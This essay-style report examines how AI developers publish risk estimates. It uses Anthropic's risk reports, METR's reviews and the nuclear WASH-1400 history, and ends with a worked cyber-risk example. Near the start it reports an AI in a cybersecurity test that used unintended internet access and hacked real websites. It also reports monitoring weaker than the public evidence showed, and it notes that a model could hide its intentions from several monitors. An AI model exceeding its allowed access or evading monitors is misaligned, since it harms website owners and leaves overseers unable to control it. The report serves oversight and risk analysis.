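Anthropic raised its overall rating for misalignment from "very low" in February to "low" in August. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the company attributed the change to recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Mowshowitz describes a test at Anthropic in which the AI had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and, in three incidents, hacked real websites. The company noticed only after events at OpenAI prompted a large review of past tests.

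Anthropic added that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low", and that it had chosen "low" because it had become less certain. Mowshowitz disagrees, arguing that the total must be at least low because Anthropic had rated the engineered term low and a sum of harms can't be smaller than any one of its terms. He is right if "low" means the same thing in both ratings, but readers can't tell whether it does without a scale.

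The report also includes a review by Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's own models. Anthropic gave an instance of the model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything. The model wrote the review in 24 minutes and disclosed its conflict of interest at the start. It called the misalignment section candid and largely faithful, but added that the decision to raise the rating had been "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. The published rating does not show this disagreement, but a range or a list of individual estimates would have shown how far apart these people were.

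Another of the model's criticisms was that Anthropic had fully redacted an incident the model rated among the most informative about alignment, when Anthropic could have published an abstract version. Anthropic called the criticisms fair. A company's own model is a weak substitute for an outside reviewer, but here its criticisms gave readers two pieces of information that were missing from the rest of the text.

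METR provided an outside review in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

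They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. This criticism is more serious than a dispute over the rating would have been, because a "low" result is poor evidence if the method might return it whether the risk is low or high.

Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Because *U* depends partly on monitoring, anyone who estimated *U* from the public text would probably have put it too low.

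### Chemical and biological weapons

The August report also changed a rating that Anthropic had already published. The company uses classifiers, programs that block dangerous output, to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. According to The Next Web, the classifiers did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms Anthropic uses to collect human feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges.

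After discovering the gap, Anthropic had a model screen what people had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from the company's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic judged it very unlikely that the gap had raised the real-world risk, but concluded that other gaps it didn't know about had become more likely. It has since changed its published rating of the risk in February from "very low" to "low".

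The February report did not account for these platforms. An explicit calculation might have included the share of use that the classifiers covered, and someone would then have had to either assume 100% or check. Publishing that figure might not have exposed the error any sooner, because outsiders knew nothing about how the platforms worked. But once the error was known, readers could have substituted the true share and seen how much the risk estimate changed. Instead, they learned only that the risk was higher than they had been told, through a one-word change in its description.

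Anthropic does give numbers for novel weapons. According to Mowshowitz, the August report divides the risk into three steps. It estimates a 1% to 10% chance that a given well-resourced actor tries to develop such a weapon, a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and, if it does, a 5% to 20% chance per decade that someone uses the weapon, deliberately or not. It treats 1 in 50 per decade as a high estimate of the overall risk and mentions estimates as low as 1 in 20,000.

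Multiplying the low ends of the three ranges gives 1 in 200,000 for a single actor, and the high ends give 1 in 500. Both overall figures are exactly ten times as large, so the calculation seems to assume about ten such actors.

Readers can also dispute these ranges one at a time, which they could not do with the misalignment ratings. Mowshowitz thinks a large state that believed it could succeed would be much more likely to try than Anthropic estimates, and he finds the range for use "crazy low", especially for accidents. Raising the top of the first range from 10% to 50% would raise the high estimate from 1 in 50 to 1 in 10 per decade.

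Readers can also roughly estimate the expected harm. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic expects damage at least ten times that of COVID-19, and the February report quotes an estimate that COVID-19 cost the world $13.8 trillion in lost output. Multiplying ten times that amount by the yearly probabilities gives between $0.7 billion and about $280 billion a year. The range is very wide and leaves out deaths, but the upper end would justify very expensive precautions.

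These numbers describe the danger, but a reader who wants to judge Anthropic needs to know how much its models add to that danger after safeguards. Anthropic describes this added risk in words, rating the biological risk as low but not negligible.

### The uplift threshold for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic has used a numerical threshold for biological risk. It tested Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, in a controlled trial that gave participants two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. A control group could use the internet but none of Anthropic's models, and a second group had Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The control group scored 25% and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%, an uplift of 2.53 times. A weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4, produced an uplift of 1.70 times. Both results were below the threshold for stronger safeguards, which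 was 2.8 times.

Anthropic repeats these figures in its February report but doesn't explain where the 2.8 threshold came from, so anyone who thinks it should have been 2 or 4 has no reasoning to dispute. The hardest part of a derivation would be estimating how a better written plan changes the chance of a real attack. A plan that scores 63% is not 2.5 times as likely to work as one that scores 25%. All the participants made critical errors, so possibly none of the plans would have worked.

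The trial was also too imprecise to show which side of the threshold the model was on. Anthropic reports the score as 63%, plus or minus 13 points. If the control group's score is held at 25%, the uplift could be from 2.0 to 3.0 times.

Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards anyway, because it was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for them. This was sensible and more cautious than the published threshold required, but it means the threshold was not the real decision rule. An outsider who knew only the figures 2.8 and 2.53 would have predicted the opposite decision.

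In its February report, Anthropic explains why it is hard to get from such tests to real-world risk. It doesn't know how skilled the attackers would be, experts disagree about how much hands-on knowledge matters, and it has to test its models on stand-ins for the dangerous tasks. For the claim that AI could materially increase the likelihood of attacks, Anthropic cites a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI about converting capability tests into risk estimates, but it doesn't adopt a figure. These uncertainties are good reasons to give a wide range but weaker reasons to give a verbal rating, because "very low" depends on the same unknowns without showing them.

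### Automated research

The February rating for automated research also involved a cut-off that readers could not check. Anthropic had a suite of tasks based on its researchers' past work, and considered that a score below 0.6 ruled out a model being equivalent to an entry-level researcher. The suite's designer chose 0.6 by judgement. Claude Opus 4.6, the company's most capable model at the time, scored 0.613.

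Since this test could no longer rule anything out, Anthropic relied more on a survey. It asked 16 technical staff whether, with better tools, the model could probably become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. The company reported that none thought so, and it rated the risk very low.

In May 2026, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this rating. The survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a no. METR also objected that the argument left out the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it. After Anthropic proposed changes, METR wrote an updated version, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which reached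 the same conclusion.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low. Its reasons included its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field, evidence that became available only after the model's release. METR would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had relied on the published case alone. So the rating was right, as far as METR could tell, but the published case did not give readers good grounds for believing it. METR also had non-public material from Anthropic, without which it would presumably have missed the miscounted answer.

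In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR agreed with the August report that the risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

### Other developers

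When the August report came out, The Next Web wrote that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. OpenAI released Astra without publishing an estimate of the remaining risk. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but doesn't specify how likely such harm would have to be before OpenAI refused to release a model.

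Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework defines its threshold for weapons of mass destruction in the right unit, additional expected harm. But it gives the amount as "at severe scale", which a reader can't compare with an estimate. Meta's February 2025 framework starts from catastrophic scenarios. It rates a model as critical if it would uniquely enable someone to carry out one of them, and as high if it would help significantly but not enough to carry one out. Neither definition includes the probability that anyone would try.

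xAI did publish numerical limits in its risk management framework of August 2025. One of them required its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. This is admirably definite, and a tester with the same set of queries could check it. But it limits how a model behaves in a test, and xAI did not translate it into a level of risk. Like Astra's refusal rate, it leaves open how many people would keep trying and what they could do with an answer.

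Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Several of the researchers also work on SaferAI's quantitative risk models, and companies score higher on their criteria for setting numerical tolerances. Koessler and colleagues doubt that risk estimates are reliable enough to drive decisions, and a company that acted on the same doubt would lose marks. But a company can state how much risk it will accept before it can measure that risk well.

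## The reasons to publish, and the record of nuclear power

Advocates of publication hope that outsiders will find mistakes in the calculations, rival developers will copy good practice, the public will be able to object to the amount of risk a company accepts, and anyone will be able to compare the estimates with later events. These goals call for different documents. A critic looking for mistakes needs the assumptions and the calculation, whereas a citizen who thinks the company takes too many risks needs its risk threshold. Nuclear power is a good test of all four hopes because US regulators published a full quantitative risk model in 1975 and people have argued about it ever since.

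### Four hopes and their difficulties

SaferAI's *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* describes an argument its researchers often encountered. One person says a company's safeguards are too weak because a certain kind of attack could kill more than a million people. The other puts the chance of that at about 5% and, when pressed, considers 5% acceptable. They disagree about how likely the attack is and how much risk is tolerable, which tests of the AI model alone can't settle. If the company had published its risk estimate and its limit, they could have started with the number in dispute. SaferAI objects that unexplained capability thresholds give critics no specific claim to dispute.

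But the worst mistakes in a risk model may be omissions. An attack that the developer didn't think of won't appear in the published calculation. Readers will notice the gap only if they know the subject well and can follow the document, so publishing several thousand impenetrable pages would achieve little.

Developers could also learn from each other. A company that sees how a competitor measured the share of attacks its filters stop can run the same measurement itself. But the final probability is much less useful to an engineer than the details of the measurement, which the competitor has more commercial reason to keep secret. If every developer adopts the first published risk model, however, they will all share its blind spots. That would defeat the purpose of building several models of the same danger, which participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop wanted.

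The argument about the public is mostly a moral one, that people should have a say in risks that others impose on them. SaferAI adds the practical reason that proper estimates would let society compare the risks of AI with those of other industries. However, comparing a counted risk with a guessed one can mislead people badly, and a company will be tempted to pick flattering comparisons. Publication also gives the public no power over the limit, because somebody with authority, usually a regulator, still has to act on the objections.

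The yearly risk of a catastrophe is the estimate people care about most, but it is the hardest to check against later events, because even decades without a catastrophe are weak evidence of how large the risk is. Intermediate estimates, such as the share of a model's use that classifiers cover, are easier to check.

### Cotra's argument for publishing evidence

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), METR researcher Ajeya Cotra makes one of the clearest recent arguments for openness. She wrote it in September, after a series of incidents in which AI systems misbehaved, and focuses on the risk that humanity loses control of AI.

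Cotra thinks companies' claims about this risk are too vague to verify. Auditing a claim that the risk is low makes little sense if nobody has agreed what would make it false. She thinks the field first needs far more concrete evidence, both from companies and from outside investigators. The investigators should test hypotheses as scientists do, instead of checking a company's "safety case" (a structured argument that a system is safe), and then publish as much of their evidence as possible.

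She expects three benefits. First, companies would learn what their competitors do in enough detail to reproduce it. Sharing these details privately is hard for social and legal reasons, so researchers at AI companies look for practical help in their rivals' public reports, and usually find too little. Second, scientists outside the companies could join the debate about safety standards. Their incentives differ from those of company employees, because a catastrophe would harm them but they gain much less from moving fast. Third, readers could judge the investigators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly one. The third benefit also applies to METR, whose reviews of Anthropic's reports rest partly on material that the public can't see.

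Cotra accepts that investigators can't publish everything. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident described its methods but left out its prompts and code. She still thinks anyone who reads the report carefully can interpret its findings about as well as she can.

This is a strong argument for publishing test results, incident records and the basis for each assumption, but a much weaker one for publishing a probability of catastrophe. Cotra doubts that anyone can confidently bound the risk even over a period of months, which counts somewhat against publishing such a figure. She also wants people to produce evidence before they try to verify formal claims, and a quantitative risk model is a formal claim. A safety team with a spare month can have to choose between running another experiment and eliciting probabilities from experts. Still, readers can't tell from the evidence alone how a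 company reached its decision. If the company used a calculation, Cotra's essay gives no reason to hide it.

### The unpublished study of 1965

US nuclear officials tried secrecy first. In 1957, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, published a study of the worst accident it could imagine. The estimated toll was 3,400 deaths and $7 billion of damage. The AEC had no method for calculating how likely such an accident was, so it asked experts, some of whom refused to give a figure.

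An update in 1965 estimated worse consequences, with perhaps 45,000 deaths, because reactors had become larger. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) reports that the AEC hired a contractor to put this number in context by adding probabilities. One method used the short operating record and could show only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of reactor operation. With 1,000 reactors, that could mean two accidents a year. The other method relied partly on judgement and gave a chance between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion per reactor per year. The AEC's staff thought the estimates were useless, and the agency did not publish the update.

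Manufacturers' own figures could be just as bad. Around 1970, engineers disagreed about how likely a reactor was to fail to shut down in an emergency. General Electric put the chance at less than one in 400 trillion. Experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put it between one in 100 and one in 10,000. If any of them was right, General Electric's figure was too low by a factor of at least 40 billion. Stephen Hanauer, an adviser at the AEC, told his superiors that the company was using "fake probabilities".

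The AEC hid the 1965 update, but campaigners knew that it existed, and a senator, Mike Gravel, asked to see it. The AEC refused but promised a new study. In 1973, under threat of a lawsuit, it released the 1965 update. The new study's estimate was reassuring, but the agency had to persuade the public to believe it after hiding a frightening one.

### WASH-1400 and its comparisons

The new study was the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400. It came from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over the AEC's regulatory work that January. Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed about 60 people for three years, and the work cost about $4 million.

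Engineers now call the method probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). Rasmussen's team drew event trees, which start from a fault such as a burst pipe and branch at each safety system according to whether it works. To estimate how often a system fails, they drew fault trees, which trace the failure back to valves, pumps and human mistakes. Wellock reproduces an early fault tree for a household water heater. The tank bursts if the relief valve sticks (A) and the gas also stays on, which happens if the temperature sensor (B), the controller (C) or the gas valve (D) fails:

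burst = A and (B or C or D)

Suppose each part has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. The gas then stays on about 3 times in 1,000, and the tank bursts about 3 times in a million. But the second figure assumes the failures are independent. If hard water jams the relief valve and the gas valve together once in 10,000 times, a burst becomes more than thirty times as likely. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it is easy to overlook.

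The officials who had paid for the study expected it to confirm the traditional guess that the chance of a meltdown was about one in a million per reactor-year. The draft estimate was one in 17,000, and the final estimate was one in 20,000. Most of the risk came from seemingly minor problems, such as small leaks and human error, rather than the huge pipe break that engineers had designed against. This is some evidence against the view that risk models merely justify what their sponsors already believe.

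But the one-in-20,000 figure did not appear until page 8 of the 12-page executive summary. The opening pages compare 100 nuclear plants with other hazards. According to these comparisons, other accidents were about 10,000 times as likely to kill large numbers of people, and an individual's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident was one in 5 billion, compared with one in 4,000 for a car accident. Further on, the summary states that a reactor accident was about as likely as a meteorite to kill 1,000 people.

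These comparisons were misleading for two reasons. They included only deaths soon after an accident, not deaths from cancer over the following decades. They also put risks with long records, such as plane crashes, beside risks that had been calculated but never observed. Wellock attributes the comparisons to James Ramey, an AEC commissioner interested in the study's value for public relations.

The same kind of study is easier to check when someone sets out the factors. Resources' *A Note on the Rasmussen Report* puts the chance of a large release of radioactivity at 5 in a million and the chance that the weather carries it over a large population at 1 in 1,000. Together these give 5 in a billion per reactor-year. Multiplying by 48,000 fatal cancers gives about 0.0002 expected deaths per reactor-year. A reader who thinks bad weather is ten times as likely can multiply the total by ten, and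 one who worries more about catastrophes than averages can look at the 48,000 fatal cancers instead.

The executive summary acknowledged that wider society should judge what risk is acceptable. But in its press release, the NRC praised the study and stressed that the risk was "very low compared with other natural and man-made risks".

### The Lewis review and Three Mile Island

In 1977 a congressman, Morris Udall, complained that the study had given a misleading impression of certainty. Seven experts appointed by the NRC, under the physicist Harold Lewis, spent a year reviewing it. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) found errors in both directions and could not tell whether the estimated chance of a meltdown was too high or too low. The study's weak treatment of common-cause failures probably made the risk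 look too small, but it also gave operators no credit for improvising during an accident, which made the risk look too large. The reviewers were certain, however, that the study understated its uncertainty. Its summary gave a factor of five either way for probabilities, and they couldn't say how much wider the range should have been.

They also called the study inscrutable. Outside reviewers had struggled to follow any calculation from start to finish, and Rasmussen's team had ignored or evaded some good criticisms of the draft. Publication alone had therefore not been enough for outsiders to check the work properly. That took a panel a year, with the cooperation of the NRC's staff.

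Lewis and colleagues nevertheless considered the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more widely. One of them, Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could use it to show with high confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than experience alone could establish. The electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, had raised much the same criticisms as the panel but disagreed about the study's final figures. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* argues that these figures probably overstated the risk and, at worst, understated it by a factor of less than four.

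On 18 January 1979, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it did not consider the overall risk estimate reliable. According to papers that its chairman, Joseph Hendrie (1979), sent to Congress, staff could still use the study to compare designs or rank accidents by importance, but they couldn't base a decision mainly on its probabilities. The NRC also told staff to send the Lewis review to everyone known to have received WASH-1400 and to include it with every copy they handed out in future. AI companies would do well to follow the same rule when they revise a published risk rating.

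Newspapers reported that the regulator had disowned its study. Tom Murley, who later ran the NRC's reactor regulation office, recalled "a chilling effect on the staff", according to the NRC blog post *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011). Ten weeks after the withdrawal, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A relief valve had stuck open and let cooling water escape, and operators misled by their instruments turned off pumps they needed.

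WASH-1400 did not include the exact sequence of events at Three Mile Island. Bartel (2016) explains in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* that the reactor was of a different make from the two Rasmussen's team had studied, and that their trees had no branch in which operators misread an instrument and switched off the pumps. But the team had identified small leaks and human error as major causes of meltdowns. They had also expected the containment building to limit the consequences of severe core damage, as it did in this accident.

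The NRC had been slow to use the findings about small leaks and human error, which had been public for more than three years by the time of the accident. Six months before it, Lewis and colleagues had complained that neither the NRC's research nor its regulation adequately reflected them. A summary that put less emphasis on comparisons with meteorites might have drawn more attention to these findings, though nobody can know.

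After the accident, official inquiries called for more use of PRA. Other countries also adopted it. A German team applied similar techniques to the Biblis plant and got similar results, and a 2012 survey found that all operating plants in the countries it covered had at least a basic PRA. The US nuclear industry learned the method too, and by 1984 it was using its own programme to argue that severe accidents were so unlikely that the NRC did not need new rules about them. Publication did spread good methods, as hoped, but companies could use those methods to argue for whatever suited them.

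### What outsiders can see of a reactor's risk

The NRC adopted safety goals in 1986, which gave the public a risk threshold to debate. For someone living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. A matching limit applies to cancer. In WASH-1400's table, accidents killed one person in 1,600 each year, so the first limit is about one in 1.6 million a year. Deaths are hard to calculate, so the NRC also uses simpler measures, mainly the frequency of core damage and of a large early release of radioactivity. Koessler and colleagues propose a similar structure for AI, in which a limit on harm underlies a more practical capability threshold.

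In 1990, the NRC followed WASH-1400 with NUREG-1150, a study of five plants. NUREG-1150 used formal procedures for expert elicitation and included a separate analysis of uncertainty, which had been the weakest part of the earlier work. Its risk estimates were generally lower than those in WASH-1400, but it also reported kinds of failure that engineers had barely recognised in 1975, such as leaking seals on coolant pumps. The NRC advised caution about any core-damage estimate below one in 100,000 per reactor-year because the analysis might be incomplete.

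In a 1995 policy statement, the NRC committed to using PRA more "to the extent supported by the state of the art", while still requiring several independent barriers whatever their calculated failure rates. Three years later, it published a guide to how its staff should judge proposed changes to plants. Staff compare core-damage frequency before and after the change and treat an increase of up to one in a million per reactor-year as small. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, point out that this difference is less sensitive to many uncertainties than either total, because the same model produces both totals. An AI developer could likewise publish how much a new safeguard lowers its risk estimate, even if it has little confidence in the total.

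The methods, the safety goals and many of the results are public. Siu and colleagues collected total core-damage estimates for 61 US reactors, mostly from licence-change requests that anyone can look up in the NRC's document system. When an operator applies to extend a licence, the NRC's published review also lists the main causes of core damage and typically explains why the estimate has changed. But most of these documents give a single number without a quantified range, nearly forty years after Lewis and colleagues criticised the treatment of uncertainty in WASH-1400.

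The detailed plant models are much less open. Operators keep their own, and the NRC maintained 75 independent models to represent the 99 plants then operating. Its staff compared these with the operators' models by visiting plants or using information the operators supplied. The staff also considered relying on industry models instead, but found problems with cost and feasibility, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of Proposed NRC Modifications to the Probabilistic Risk Assessment Process*. For one later study, which follows accidents through to their effects on public health, the NRC used data that an operator volunteered, changing some of it to fit the agency's own methods and assumptions.

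The NRC also restricted access for security reasons. After the attacks of September 2001, it took down its website and restored it without documents it thought might help terrorists.

A citizen can thus find a plant's estimated core-damage frequency, its main causes and the rule the regulator applies, but usually can't rerun the calculation. The regulator can, using a model that its own staff maintain. AI developers who cite nuclear power as a precedent for keeping detailed models confidential should remember that the regulator can do this.

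### Predicted and actual accidents

The estimates that Siu and colleagues collected averaged about one core-damage accident in 20,000 reactor-years, and ranged from one in 250,000 to one in 10,000. The average matches the estimate in WASH-1400, but Siu and colleagues call a similar match for the whole US fleet largely a coincidence, because WASH-1400 did not quantify the risk from earthquakes or fires.

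The actual record looks worse, and how much worse depends on what people count. The third row below comes from Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?*, and the other rows are based on data from Siu and colleagues.

| Reactors counted | Accidents | Reactor-years | One accident in about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide, broad definition, Fukushima as three | 11 | 14,400 | 1,300 reactor-years |
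| Worldwide, doubtful cases removed, Fukushima as three | 6 | 15,400 | 2,600 reactor-years |
| Worldwide to 2021, Fukushima as one | 10 | 19,000 | 1,900 reactor-years |
| US light-water reactors | 1 | 3,840 | 3,800 reactor-years |

The US row contains only one accident, Three Mile Island, which doesn't disprove the US estimates. If the true rate were one accident in 20,000 reactor-years, there would still be about a one in six chance of at least one in 3,840 reactor-years. The world record is stronger evidence against the estimates. At the same rate, 15,400 reactor-years should have produced fewer than one accident on average. The second row includes four, even with Fukushima counted as one, and the chance of four or more would be under 1%.

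Siu and colleagues object that a world average treats every reactor as identical. Chernobyl was very different from American plants, and operators have made many improvements since the early accidents. Within the United States, risk estimates for different plants differ by more than a factor of ten. These are good reasons not to regulate a particular plant by the world average, but they give less support to the calculated figures, whose published ranges typically leave out errors in the model itself, ageing and deliberate attack. Siu and colleagues accept that a large gap between global statistics and PRA results can be a useful reason to re-examine standard modelling practices.

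Outsiders have also used published assumptions to question the estimates. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a US campaign group, objects that plant risk studies assume full compliance with safety rules, although more than a thousand violations are reported each year. It also objects that the studies assume pressure vessels cannot fail, even though embrittlement forced the Yankee Rowe plant to close. Publication should make specific criticisms like these possible. Readers can check each one, which they could not do if the industry had said only that the risk was low.

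The individual parts of the calculations have done better than the totals. Siu and colleagues report that early PRAs relied on expert judgement to estimate how often accidents would begin, and that these estimates were higher than later statistics showed. When analysts compared predicted and recorded reliability for five types of safety system, the two agreed reasonably well for four, and there was too little data to judge the fifth. Accurate figures for the parts can still give an optimistic total if modellers miss a common cause of several failures or a whole route to an accident. Such omissions would fit the record, though differences between countries and generations of reactor could also explain much of it.

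Estimates have become smaller, and those for new reactor designs range from one in 500,000 to one in 25 million per reactor-year. All are below the level at which the NRC advised caution in 1990. Nobody will have enough operating experience to test them for a very long time.

### How AI differs

AI risk modellers face several of the problems that Rasmussen's team faced. The accidents that matter most are rare or have never happened, the organisation paying for the estimate often wants a reassuring answer, and a single cause can defeat several safeguards at once. For example, an AI model that can hide its intentions from one monitor may well be able to hide them from another. SaferAI argues in *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* that even poor early estimates helped nuclear power, because they pushed experts to publish their methods and improve them under outside scrutiny. The history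 supports this, though much of the pressure came from Congress and a partial meltdown.

But nuclear engineers had several advantages that AI developers lack. They had records of how pumps and valves had failed in other uses, and they knew what each part was for. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) stress in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that developers fit the inner workings of an AI model to data and have no complete blueprint of its logic. A fault tree for such a system would have few known components at the ends of its branches. Reactors also stay in service for decades, so analysts can correct a plant's risk model as experience builds up. AI developers replace their models within months, often before anyone has learned much about how the old ones fail.

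The nuclear record is even less informative about misuse. Reactor PRAs generally leave out sabotage and other deliberate attacks, whereas risk models for cyberattacks and biological weapons are mainly about attackers. Attackers, unlike pumps and valves, respond to defences, so their numbers and intentions change. Engineers' ability to estimate component failures fairly well is therefore no evidence that anyone can estimate how many people will try to build a weapon.

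Access is easier to change. Touzet and colleagues suggest one arrangement, in which developers build risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits fixed in advance. METR's reviews resemble the audit, but they cover only parts of one company's reports, and that company, Anthropic, decides what METR sees. The NRC, by contrast, can inspect plants and compare an operator's figures with those from the NRC's own model.

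Reactor regulators also never had to rely on the estimates alone. In the 1960s, General Electric wanted containment buildings to be designed on the assumption that emergency cooling would largely work. The AEC refused to relax its containment requirements in exchange for more reliable cooling, because it valued independent barriers of different kinds. At Three Mile Island, the core melted but the containment building held. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they examined combine firm requirements of this kind with probabilities, and they argue that AI's opacity makes comparable guarantees hard to provide. An AI developer without an equivalent of the containment building has to rely more on its risk estimate than a reactor operator does, and it has much less evidence to support that estimate.

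## Checking a published model: a worked example and the limits of precision

This dependence gives outsiders more reason to test an AI developer's risk estimate. If they have the inputs, they can do much of the testing with a calculator.

### One threshold, many possible meanings

This example and its figures are invented. A developer wants to set a capability threshold for one class of cyberattack, which already costs victims $200 million a year. It expects criminals with access to its AI model to make 1.5 times as many attempts. It also expects each attempt to be *u* times as likely to succeed, and it has to decide how large *u* may become. The damage from each successful attack stays the same. The developer believes its safeguards would remove 80% of the added loss, and it will tolerate $100 million a year of added loss.

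Without safeguards, yearly losses would rise from 200 to 200 × 1.5*u* (in millions of dollars), an increase of 200 × (1.5*u* − 1). The safeguards leave a fifth of that, so the condition is

0.2 × 200 × (1.5*u* − 1) ≤ 100

Dividing both sides by 40 gives 1.5*u* − 1 ≤ 2.5, so *u* can be at most about 2.3. The developer could now announce that it will withhold any model that makes attackers more than 2.3 times as likely to succeed.

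A reader who saw only that number would learn very little, because fairly modest changes to the assumptions move it a long way:

| Change to the assumptions | Highest acceptable *u* |
|---|---|
| None | 2.3 |
| Safeguards remove 60% of the added loss | 1.5 |
| Safeguards remove 90% of the added loss | 4.0 |
| Baseline loss is $100 million a year | 4.0 |
| Attempts double | 1.75 |
| Tolerance is $50 million a year | 1.5 |

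A smaller baseline loosens the threshold because the same multiple then adds fewer dollars. This is awkward, since the baseline is often among the worst-measured inputs.

Very different companies can also arrive at the same threshold. If a second developer's safeguards remove only 60% of the added loss but it tolerates $200 million a year, its threshold is also 2.3. It accepts twice as much harm as the first developer, and nobody could tell from the published number. If the first developer's safeguards also removed only 60%, it would be allowing twice as much harm as it intended without knowing it.

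A reader who has the full calculation can also check it for other problems. Probabilities can't exceed 100%, so if half of all attempts already succeed, *u* can't be more than 2 and no model will cross the threshold. The multiplication also doesn't work for attacks that don't happen yet. Murray and colleagues give the example of unskilled hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium-processing plant. Multiplying a baseline of zero always gives zero, so the modeller has to estimate the number of future attacks directly, which is a different and harder task.

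The total risk a developer accepts also depends on what the $100 million covers. If the developer allows that much for each of ten classes of attack, it has accepted $1 billion a year. Murray and colleagues propose starting from a general limit and working out each modelled scenario's share of it. That requires knowing how much of the total risk the scenarios represent, but their own nine cyber scenarios were too narrow to give a total.

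The baseline also needs a date. If the developer measures it again before each release, losses from last year's AI-assisted attacks become part of this year's baseline. Five releases could each add the permitted $100 million, and yearly losses would grow from $200 million to $700 million without any release exceeding the limit. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) calls this "risk creep". A fixed baseline avoids the problem, but it can put a careful developer at a disadvantage if its rivals keep releasing models regardless.

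Finally, *u* describes real attacks, but developers test their models on substitute tasks, so the developer should also publish its estimate of how a gain on those tasks translates into *u*.

### How errors multiply

So far every input has been a single number. Real inputs come with ranges, and the ranges compound when the inputs are multiplied.

Suppose the added loss is the product of five factors, and that for each one the developer is 90% confident that the true value lies between a third of its best estimate and three times that estimate. Suppose also that each factor follows a lognormal distribution, which means that its logarithm follows the familiar bell curve. If the factors are independent, some will probably turn out too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel. The combined range is therefore narrower than 3⁵, or 243-fold, either way. On a logarithmic scale, independent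 uncertainties combine by squares, as the sides of a right-angled triangle do, which gives

3^√5 ≈ 12

The product is uncertain by a factor of about 12 in either direction. If its central estimate is $50 million a year, the 90% range is about $4 million to $580 million.

The mean loss is also about three times the median, or roughly $150 million. Losses can't fall below zero but can be very large, and the rare large ones pull up the mean. The worst 5% of outcomes account for some 44% of the mean.

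With a tolerance of $100 million, the developer could truthfully report, from the same calculation, that its median estimate is half the limit, that its expected harm is one and a half times the limit, or that there is about a one in three chance that the true figure exceeds the limit. A tolerance stated as expected harm has to be compared with the mean, and using the median instead is an error in the developer's favour.

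Real estimates behave similarly. When Murray and colleagues calculated total losses from the human experts' answers about ransomware, the mean was so far above the median that it lay outside the middle half of the results. The tails became heavier as the experts considered more capable AI. The language model's answers showed no such pattern, so a developer that uses a language model in place of experts may publish a range that is too narrow where it knows least.

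Even the experts' ranges covered only uncertainty about the average attack, and probably left out the spread between ordinary attacks and disastrous ones. Murray and colleagues think leaving this out probably understates the total where a few huge losses dominate, and they recommend modelling extreme losses separately.

All this assumed independent factors. Correlation between them means that if one estimate is too low, the others probably are too, so the errors cancel less. The effect on the five-factor example is large:

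| Correlation between each pair of factors | 90% range, either way | Mean as a multiple of the median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12-fold | 3 |
| 0.2 | 27-fold | 7 |
| 0.5 | 70-fold | 28 |
| 1 | 243-fold | 264 |

Even a weak correlation of 0.2 more than doubles both the range and the mean. The central estimate doesn't change, so a reader who looks only at that estimate would miss the effect.

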